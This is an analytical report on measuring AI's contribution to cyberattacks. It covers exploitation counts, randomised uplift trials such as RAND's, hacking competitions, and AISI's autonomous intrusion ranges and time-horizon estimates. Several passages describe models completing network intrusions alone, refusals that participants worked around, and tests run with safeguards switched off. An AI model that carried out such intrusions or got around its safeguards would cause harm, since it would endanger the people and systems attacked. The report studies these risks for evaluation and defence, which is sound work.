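A third clock starts when a software flaw becomes public and ends when somebody first sees an attacker use it. The starting point matters because a patch may come out before or after the disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch is publicly available, so a clock that starts with the patch gives a negative time for these flaws.

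The latest large count comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on the research, gives totals of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the monthly averages:

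| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others (by subtraction) | 2.5 | 7 |

If the total includes all the zero-days, flaws that already had a patch nearly tripled in number and account for 60 percent of the increase. This fits Google's conclusion that attackers are mainly getting better at turning known flaws into working attacks. One would also expect AI to help with this, since attackers can use a patch to work out where the flaw is. However, Google wrote only that it was "possible" that attackers were finding it easier or more efficient to use AI for this.

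These counts of flaws do not measure speed. Google's example of speed was a flaw in BeyondTrust software, which one group of attackers exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Researchers' AI agent had discovered the flaw, but Greig's account does not establish whether any of the six groups used AI. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) finds that the time from disclosure to exploitation is shrinking and credits automation and AI-assisted tools together, so it is impossible to tell how much AI added to ordinary scripts.

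Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Some of the additional flaws would probably have been worth exploiting even if attackers had worked exactly as before. AI could therefore have increased the number of exploited flaws by helping researchers find and publish more flaws, even if no attacker used it.

Other counts show different trends. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in July that the number of exploited flaws in the US government's catalogue had not risen that year. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogues, lists 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's total. It dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, which may be long after attackers began using it. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape*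 (2026) counted 73 high-impact flaws in August, 14 percent fewer than in July, even though disclosures peaked in August.

The counts could all be correct, since each uses its own definition. Google Threat Intelligence Group also cautions that its zero-day figures may miss some cases and can change as investigators discover past incidents. Changes in the most recent month are therefore particularly unreliable.

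Recent averages of the time to exploitation are also biased towards speed. Suppose attackers first use half of all exploited flaws 5 days after disclosure and the other half after 200 days, an average of about 100 days. An analyst who checks 30 days after disclosure will find only the first half and calculate an average of 5 days. To compare years fairly, the analyst would have to track each flaw for the same length of time, for instance by calculating the share that attackers exploited within 30 days.

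### What would show that AI made attacks faster

To estimate how much AI speeds up attacks, a study could follow groups that adopted AI and similar groups that did not, over the same period and against similar victims. The average speed of attacks in 2026 is less useful because it doesn't provide a baseline. Suppose both kinds of group used to take ten days to steal data, and the adopters now take four days and the others six. The adopters are six days faster, but four of those days probably have other causes, such as better conventional tools, because the groups without AI also became four days faster. The best estimate of AI's effect is the remaining two days.

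This method works only if the two sets of groups would have improved at the same rate without AI. That is doubtful, because the most ambitious attackers are probably the first to adopt it. Investigators could reduce the problem by studying sudden interruptions in access to AI. If a provider bans a group's accounts or goes down for a day, and the group's intrusions slow down until it finds a replacement, AI was probably saving the group time.

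Either approach requires knowing which attacks used AI, and AI use often leaves little evidence. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's script for exploiting a zero-day. Google had high confidence that AI had helped, partly because the script contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. An attacker who deleted those would have left much less evidence. If investigators counted such attacks as unassisted, attacks with and without AI would look more alike than they are, and AI's effect would seem too small.

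### AI's presence and its share of the work

Clues like these can show that AI took part in an attack, but not how much of the work it did. The criminals in Google's case may have spent an hour or a month on everything besides the script.

Many widely quoted statistics measure only whether AI was used. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* refers to a survey in which 84 percent of ransomware victims reported that the attackers had used AI. That result is compatible with very different AI shares of the work. If all the attacks involved equal amounts of work and AI did 5 percent of it in each attack where it appeared, its share of the total would be about 4 percent. If it did 90 percent, its share would be about 76 percent.

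Victims are also poorly placed to judge how much AI helped the attacker. They may see a well-written email or hear a convincing voice on the phone, but they rarely see the attacker's tools. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) found that 65 percent of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, but they had experienced only one version of the attack, so they had no comparison.

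Growth figures can be misread in a similar way. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. There may have been many additional attacks, or the same attackers may have launched about as many as before and used AI in more of them.

Claims about AI's share of the work are rarer, and they can lose their context. Security Boulevard's *AI and RaaS Alter Threat Landscape, New Ransomware Groups Grow by 30%* (2026) relays a finding from the security company Quorum Cyber that state-backed attackers automate as many as 90 percent of an intrusion. This figure is a maximum, so a single case could justify it. It matches the top of Anthropic's range for the 2025 espionage campaign and may come from there.

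To estimate a typical human share, investigators would have to divide up the work in many intrusions using the same counting rule. Some have begun to divide up the work. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) separated the parts of a ransomware attack that showed a person at the keyboard from those that an AI agent ran. The attack was the first of this kind that his company, Bitdefender, had investigated.

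## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An incident report can describe what an attacker did with AI, but not what the same attacker would have done without it. A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison. Researchers recruit a group of people, decide by chance who gets AI, and set everyone the same tasks. Chance tends to spread skill, patience and experience evenly between the two groups, so the people without AI show roughly how the others would have done without it. Uplift is then a subtraction:

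uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 38 of 100 people with AI break into a practice network, compared with 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. A trial measures this difference directly, whereas Anthropic had to guess how large a team the attacker in the 2025 espionage campaign would have needed without AI.

The subtraction is reliable only if everyone in the AI group has the same AI and nobody in the control group uses any, and both conditions are hard to meet. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. One researcher preparing a cyber study noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Another expected more cheating than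 in a drug trial, because people in the control group can easily find a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the AI group did, an uplift of 18 points would be measured as about 14.

The result also depends on what the control group may use. According to Paskov and colleagues, some studies allow only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. A trial whose control group has only internet search measures what AI adds to a search engine, not what a new model adds for someone who already has an older one.

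### The RAND trial

In an early study in 2024, Meta had 62 employees, half of them security experts, spend an hour on hacking challenges without AI and then an hour with its Llama 3 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) reported no significant uplift, but the study could detect only large effects.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, later commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a US research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.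 Participants had eight hours for the challenges.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Aguirre and colleagues describe the participants' skill tiers as novices and technical participants. Some technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the study was about attackers below expert level.

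| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, compared with finishers without it | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Estimates of how much AI helped people complete a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced differences of that size. The same was true of the novices' gain in speed.

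AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Early help can greatly increase the share who finish. Suppose half of novices get past the first question without AI, and 40 percent of those finish, so 20 percent finish overall. If AI raised the first figure to 95 percent but didn't help afterwards, 38 percent would finish.

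This example is probably too simple, because the extra people who got past the first question with AI's help would tend to be weaker than those who could do it alone, and so less likely to finish unless AI also helped them later. For the same reason, comparing results on later questions only among the people who reached them could make AI look less helpful than it was.

Half of the approximately 78 people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups to deal with it. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards. Someone using a model without safeguards, or a criminal with weeks to find a way around them, might have gained more.

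### How many people a trial needs

The lack of significant results doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result. For two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

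The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. If AI raises completion from 20 to 38 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3956 / 0.0324, or about 96 people per group. The two groups would need 192 novices in total, but RAND had 157 participants of all skill levels.

The 20 percent starting point is an assumption. Detecting an 18-point rise would take about 55 people per group if the starting point were 5 percent, and about 117 if it were 40 percent.

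If half of RAND's participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. The trial would then have had only about a 43 percent chance of detecting a real rise in novices' success rate from 20 to 38 percent. For an observed rise of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would have run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. That result could mean that AI did nothing or that it nearly tripled the number of novices who succeeded.

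Small trials can also exaggerate uplift. In this example, the measured rise would have to be about 20 points to count as significant, so a trial could detect the true effect of 18 points only by overestimating it. Collecting only the significant results from many such trials would therefore overstate uplift.

Even if none of 78 people with AI had completed one of the harder chains, the true success rate could have been nearly 4 percent. A rate that low in a trial might still matter a lot in the world, where thousands of people could try and a few successes could do serious damage.

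Larger studies are expensive. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55, a study could reliably detect a rise from 20 percent only if the rise was about 24 points or more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger study of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams, but they divided these among four subjects and three experimental groups, which left an average of 44 teams for each combination of subject and group.

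Counting partial progress would get more information from the same number of people. If only complete attacks matter, a novice who answers six questions out of ten and one who answers none both count as failures. Several researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended measuring the smaller tasks within a long one. Partial scores would also show which stage AI makes easier, though a trial might find a clear improvement in early stages without showing that anyone can complete an attack.

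### Speed among the people who finished

RAND's speed figures have the baseline that incident reports lack, but they don't directly measure campaign compression because they compare only people who finished, and AI affects who finishes. Random assignment makes the full groups with and without AI similar, but it doesn't make the finishers in one group similar to those in the other.

Suppose each group has 100 novices. Without AI, only the 20 most able finish, taking 4 hours on average. With AI, the 20 most able finish in 2 hours, and 18 weaker novices also finish, in 6 hours. The average with AI is (20 × 2 + 18 × 6) / 38, or 3.9 hours. Comparing only the people who finished would show almost no gain in speed, although AI made the most able novices twice as fast.

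The bias can also make the speedup look too large. If the 20 most able participants still took 4 hours with AI, but the other 18 copied a working answer and finished in 1 hour, the average would fall to 2.6 hours. Finishers with AI would appear 1.6 times faster, even though AI saved no time for anyone who could have finished without it. RAND's figure of 2.2 for novices may therefore be too low or too high.

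The ratio may also depend on very few people. With 39 novices per group and the completion rates assumed above, about 8 people would have finished without AI and 15 with AI, so one unusually slow person could change it noticeably.

A better comparison would include everyone, reporting the share of each group that had finished after two, four and eight hours and counting people who gave up as unfinished. This would preserve the random assignment. It would combine speed with success, but defenders may need to know both together, since an attacker who would have been quick but gave up is not much of a threat.

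### RAND's second test

RAND researchers soon returned to the same challenges with AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use for all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when processes stopped responding.

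Sperisen and colleagues conclude that challenges beyond the reach of most participants in 2025 were, by April 2026, open to anyone who could install Claude Code. The first trial remains good evidence about what people could do with the chatbots of August 2025. But by the time RAND published it, on 28 May 2026, it was already a poor guide to what a novice could do with the best available tools.

The uplift the agents would give novices is less certain, because the second test had no human participants and no control group. The first trial can serve as a rough substitute for a control group. Almost nobody in it completed the harder chains without AI, so the uplift on those chains would be close to the share of novices who could get an agent to finish them. That would be nearly 100 percentage points if every novice could do what the researchers did, and about 25 points, still a large effect,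 if only a quarter could install the software, keep it running and recognise when it had finished.

The researchers used prompts that a novice could have written, but they already knew the challenges and what a solution looked like. When a process hung, they could tell that something was wrong, whereas a beginner might have waited for hours or believed a false report of success. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, though they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

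One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which made its run faster and cheaper than it would have been on a fresh system. The saving in dollars could not have been large, because the total bill was so small. The researchers treat this reuse of earlier progress as a new risk, since an agent might exploit a system that an earlier attacker had left partly broken into.

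RAND's later study used newer models and had them act as agents instead of advising a person. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would have to test the old models as agents and give participants the new ones as chatbots.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the switch to agents. The researchers studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest who could use an assistant based on Claude models. In parallel, they ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges with the same models. The best agent would have come second overall, after running for about four hours at a cost of about $95.

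This suggests that the person was often the bottleneck. Participants tended to paste in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", and many left out details that the model needed. The median gap between a suggested command and the user's reply with its output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected less than 1 percent of suggested commands. Measured by number of actions, the person did much of the work in these exchanges, but AI made many of the decisions. Taking the person out of the loop removed someone who relayed commands and output more than they supervised the model.

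However, the top agent was the best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, and some of the others did badly. One scaffold's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when the researchers switched it to the weakest model. Each agent also got up to three attempts at a challenge. So the contest shows that agents can get much more out of the same model than many people do, but not that every agent will. In RAND's case, the newer models and the switch to agents probably both helped.

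Refusals may be another reason people did worse than agents. In the contest, 91 percent of the problems with safeguards occurred in the logs of people with little experience of AI. For example, one participant asked for a target's social security number, and the model refused. Tang and colleagues noticed that the autonomous agents didn't have these problems, and suspect that much of the participants' frustration came from how they worded their requests. If so, safeguards may hold back unskilled people more than skilled ones, but only while those people write their own prompts.

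### Whether novices gain more

In RAND's trial, novices appeared to gain more from AI than technical participants did, both in completing the easiest chain and in speed. Researchers call this skill-levelling, because it narrows the gap between less and more skilled people. This effect is directly relevant to required operator skill.

Confirming that novices gain more than technical participants is even harder than confirming the novices' 18-point rise. If novices go from 20 to 38 percent and technical participants from 85 to 90, a trial would need about 285 people in each of four groups, or about 1,140 altogether, to have 80 percent power to show that the first rise is bigger.

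Which group AI helped more also depends on how one measures improvement. In this example, AI added more successes among novices, but it prevented a larger share of the technical participants' failures (a third, compared with less than a quarter for novices). Technical participants could have gained at most 15 points because so many already succeeded without AI. The number of added successes is more useful for estimating how many new attackers there might be.

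A far larger set of results comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams, all of which attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73 percent) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (about 46 percent) of the human-only teams.

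The gap narrowed among higher-ranked teams, while the difference in speed grew:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams | AI teams' speed relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10 percent | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5 percent | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. AI's advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Hack The Box interprets this to mean that AI extends what less experienced people can do and mainly speeds up experts.

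However, teams chose whether to use AI, and those that had built or obtained a hacking agent by November 2025 were probably not typical. Suppose that AI made no difference, and that strong teams solve 30 percent of challenges and ordinary teams 10 percent. If half the AI teams were strong but only a tenth of the human teams were, the AI teams would solve 20 percent on average and the human teams 12 percent. AI would then appear to raise the solve rate by two thirds.

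A later competition offers some evidence of this kind of selection. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 contest for company security teams had registered accounts for AI agents, compared with only 54 teams in the whole contest. Agents may have helped those 17 teams reach the top, or already strong teams may have been the most interested in agents. Hack The Box accepts that the association doesn't prove that agents improved results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* remarks that the teams that brought agents were the ones that least needed help.

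Agent accounts in that contest earned 4.6 percent of the points. This figure is closer to a minimum for AI's share of the work than to the full share, because a person could have solved a challenge with a chatbot and submitted the answer from an ordinary account.

Ranking the NeuroGrid teams does not solve the selection problem, because AI may have affected the rankings. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could have finished in the top 5 percent and counted as elite, so the best AI teams and the best human teams may have had quite different levels of human skill. AI also had less room to improve the results of top teams. If elite human teams solved an average of 20 of the 36 challenges, for instance, AI teams could have solved at most 1.8 times as many.

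The size of the advantage also depends on how it is calculated. Hack The Box obtained the 3.2 figure by dividing the AI solve rate by the human one for each challenge and averaging the results. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI solve rate was 27 percent and the human rate was 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers those rates to about 20 and 7 percent, a ratio of about 2.7. Averaging the ratios gives a higher figure because a challenge that very few human teams solved can have a very large ratio, which raises the average.

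The speed figures have the finisher problem described above, since they come from the median time among teams that solved each challenge. Accounts also differ. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams, whereas Hack The Box's briefing puts them 43 percent ahead. Both could be true if Help Net Security was using means, because a few teams stuck for a day would raise the mean and barely affect the median. According to Hack The Box's announcement, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

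Results from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University contest aimed largely at students, also fit the idea that AI helps beginners. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analysed six years of data. The average newcomer solved four times as many hard problems in 2026 as in 2021. The share of hard challenges that participants solved rose from 5–7 percent in earlier years to more than 18 percent, with the sharpest change in 2026.

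Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, and the size and suddenness of the change make that likely. But their data don't record who used AI on which challenge, and the challenges and participants changed from year to year. The top 50 teams all got full marks in 2026. AI may have made them equally capable, or the contest may just have become too easy to distinguish between them.

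Expertise with AI may matter as much as expertise in hacking. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 64 percent of participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about using AI got intermediate or high scores. Among those with little experience of either, 85 percent solved one challenge or none. The study had only 41 participants and relied on self-reported skill, so these percentages are rough. Still, "novice" seems too broad a category. A trial of people new to both hacking and AI could find little uplift, even though many would-be attackers may know AI tools well.

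The same contest also suggests that averages can mislead. One participant with no hacking experience used the assistant to learn unfamiliar concepts, asked follow-up questions and solved several challenges. Other beginners repeatedly pasted in the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13 percent of the time. If a few novices gain a great deal and the rest gain almost nothing, the average uplift will be modest even though defenders should worry about those few.

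### Keeping trials up to date

Few newer cyber studies have human participants, and some of those are tiny. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent-based tool. A case like this can suggest how people learn with AI, but it can't be used to estimate uplift because it has no comparison group.

Part of the difficulty is that trials take months and models change in the meantime. RAND's trial began with models from 2025, and agents had solved its hardest challenges within a month of its publication. The same problem arises in biology. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 trial in which AI had not helped novices with laboratory work. They found that the models of the time had frequently given wrong advice and that 2026 models did better.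 The original result therefore partly reflected the weaknesses of those models rather than a lasting limit on what written advice can do.

Users' skill with AI also changes over time. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished between how well people can use AI for a task today and how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial measures the first, but people worried about safety often want to know the second. Giving participants several weeks of training with an agent before the trial would bring it closer to measuring the second, but would also make the study slower and more expensive.

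Participants also differ from attackers in ways that training won't remove. They have no victim to extort and no risk of arrest, and they may give up on a frustrating exercise that a criminal would pursue for weeks. The systems they attack are usually passive. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an intrusion, especially since AI may be helping defenders too. A researcher working on a cyber trial, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, questioned whether uplift matters if the test isn't realistic.

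Hacking competitions could provide the number of participants that trials lack. Organisers could offer free access to an AI agent to every team that wanted one, and decide by lottery which teams got it in the first half of the contest and which in the second. Comparing the two groups in the first half would deal with self-selection, because all the teams wanted AI. Some teams would bring their own agents, so organisers would need separate rules or a separate league for the experiment. If they kept the challenges unpublished, they could repeat the experiment each time a major new model came out.

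## Tests in which the model works alone

Testing a model is quicker if researchers give it a target and a goal and then leave it alone. People do almost nothing during the attack, and the score reflects how far the model gets. These tests measure autonomy directly, at least for the stages of an attack they include, but provide only indirect evidence of uplift.

A model that completes an attack alone could probably do the same for a novice, as RAND's second test suggested. But a model that gets stuck may still help a person who can solve the step that stopped it, so a low score is weak evidence that the model provides little uplift.

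The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It uses 96 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, and several larger cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the narrow tasks by the experience a person would typically need. The lowest level requires a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest requires ten or more years in the field. No model could complete a task at the highest level before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

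These levels describe the skill of the person whose work the model does, not the skill its user needs. Someone using a model that solves a ten-year expert's task may need no security experience, or may need enough to check the answer.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network.

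AISI counts how many runs reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. A run on The Last Ones also stops if the model uses up its budget, normally 100 million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version finished it more often and also became the first to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That summer, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives results on The Last Ones from these reports, including CAISI (2026). Empty cells mark figures the reports don't give.

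| Model | Runs finished | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 | | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models, summer 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between 3 and 6 successes about 37 percent of the time, because each version had only ten attempts. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is another reason to think it was better.

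Small improvements at each step can also greatly increase the number of finished runs. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, raising a model's success rate at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would double the share of runs it finishes, from 30 to 60 percent.

The average number of steps changes more gradually, but it isn't a share of the work. The steps would take an expert about 38 minutes each on average, but some must take much longer than others, so Kimi K3's average of 17 could represent much more or much less than half of the 20 hours. When a model gets stuck, its ability on later steps also goes untested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, which is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

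Whether a model finishes also depends on how long the testers let it run. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal whose attack was progressing would have little reason to stop there, and a success rate of one in ten would not necessarily deter them. If each run cost $50, they would pay about $500 on average for one complete attack, as long as the failed attempts did not alert the victim.

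### Zero Energy

By December 2026, AISI had a harder range, called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security, whose designers planted no way to break in and had no particular route in mind. The earlier ranges each contained an intended route, so a model that kept looking would eventually find a way in.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK cyber test in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a solution as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time taken by the fastest run.

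GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row on this range are strong evidence of autonomy. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of such a streak, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools for the first time on its ranges.

The result doesn't show how much faster the models are than people. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Building a network is a different job from breaking into it, so the five months are not a baseline for human speed.

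A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they had already gained a foothold. The result therefore doesn't measure how well they would have broken in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately, which would help show which stages still need a person.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test. An attacker using the public version can draw on the model's ability only to the extent that they can get around those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards are less of an obstacle, since they did not stop the model from attempting attacks in the AISI and CAISI tests.

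### How to estimate a time horizon

A model's results on a range apply to that range. Researchers use a time horizon to summarise results on many tasks in a single number, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. METR developed the method for software engineering in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and others have adapted it to hacking. It has five steps:

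1. Collect tasks of many lengths, and time human experts on them or estimate how long they would take.
2. Run the model on every task, preferably several times, and record its successes.
3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 50 or 80 percent.
5. Repeat this for models released at different times, and fit a growth curve to the horizons to get a doubling time.

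Peters (2025) explains that the curve in the third step comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. Here the human time, T, takes the place of difficulty. One way to write the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ T)))

P is the chance of success, H is the 50 percent time horizon, and a determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 4 hours and a is 0.7, the model succeeds at about 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore about one hour.

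The time horizon is measured in human hours. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one of AISI's tasks that could take an expert about 12 hours. That would make the model about 69 times as fast as the expert on this task, but the task would count towards the time horizon as a 12-hour success even if the model had taken all day.

Human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty on average. In METR's original data, it accounted for 83 percent of the variation in models' success rates. But models often fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and succeed at some that take people a long time. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 hacking challenges that the company sorted by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. A curve that assumes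 success falls steadily with difficulty would fit those results badly.

### How fast time horizons are growing

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80 percent horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

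| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Usual token budget per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Human times | Experts timed on over a third of tasks; estimates for the rest | Study involved ten professional security experts |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 5.7 months |
| Growth per year at that rate | 5.9 times | 4.3 times |

The one-month difference would become important if the trends continued, because after two years horizons would be about 34 times as long at AISI's rate and about 19 times as long at Lyptus's. But the two estimates are not precise enough to show a real disagreement. AISI's estimate was 8 months in November 2025, and leaving out any single model could move its later estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The different success rates may not matter much either, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the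 same rate if the steepness of the curve stays the same.

The later models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, though in May AISI did not know whether growth had become permanently faster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking tests in a different way and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of its trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Most of those tests measure how well a model can write exploits, so they cover much less than a whole campaign.

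The choice of method affects the length of a horizon even more than it affects the growth rate. In mid-2025, Peters found that the best models had a 50 percent horizon of six minutes. Lyptus, which Peters helped to set up, later found horizons of just over three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026. That is about 31 times as long, or nearly five doublings, which would take 28 months at Lyptus's rate, but the models were less than a year apart.

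Some of this jump was real, but the methods had also changed. Peters had given each model one attempt per task and limited it to 15 or 25 tool uses on the hacking challenges. Most of the human times were rough estimates made with help from AI, partly based on how quickly the first team in a competition had solved similar challenges. The first team to finish is faster than a typical expert, so using its time makes tasks look shorter and lowers the horizon. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) planned to pay a security professional for better estimates and to run each task several times.

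The choice of experts affects a model's time horizon even when the task times come from real competitions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) calculated time horizons from a hacking contest and found that they changed with the share of top human teams counted as experts. If the experts take twice as long on every task, the horizon doubles, although the model has not improved.

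### What a larger token budget changes

When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If horizons double every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker can therefore get much more from an existing model by spending more on tokens, and a horizon is hard to interpret without knowing the token budget.

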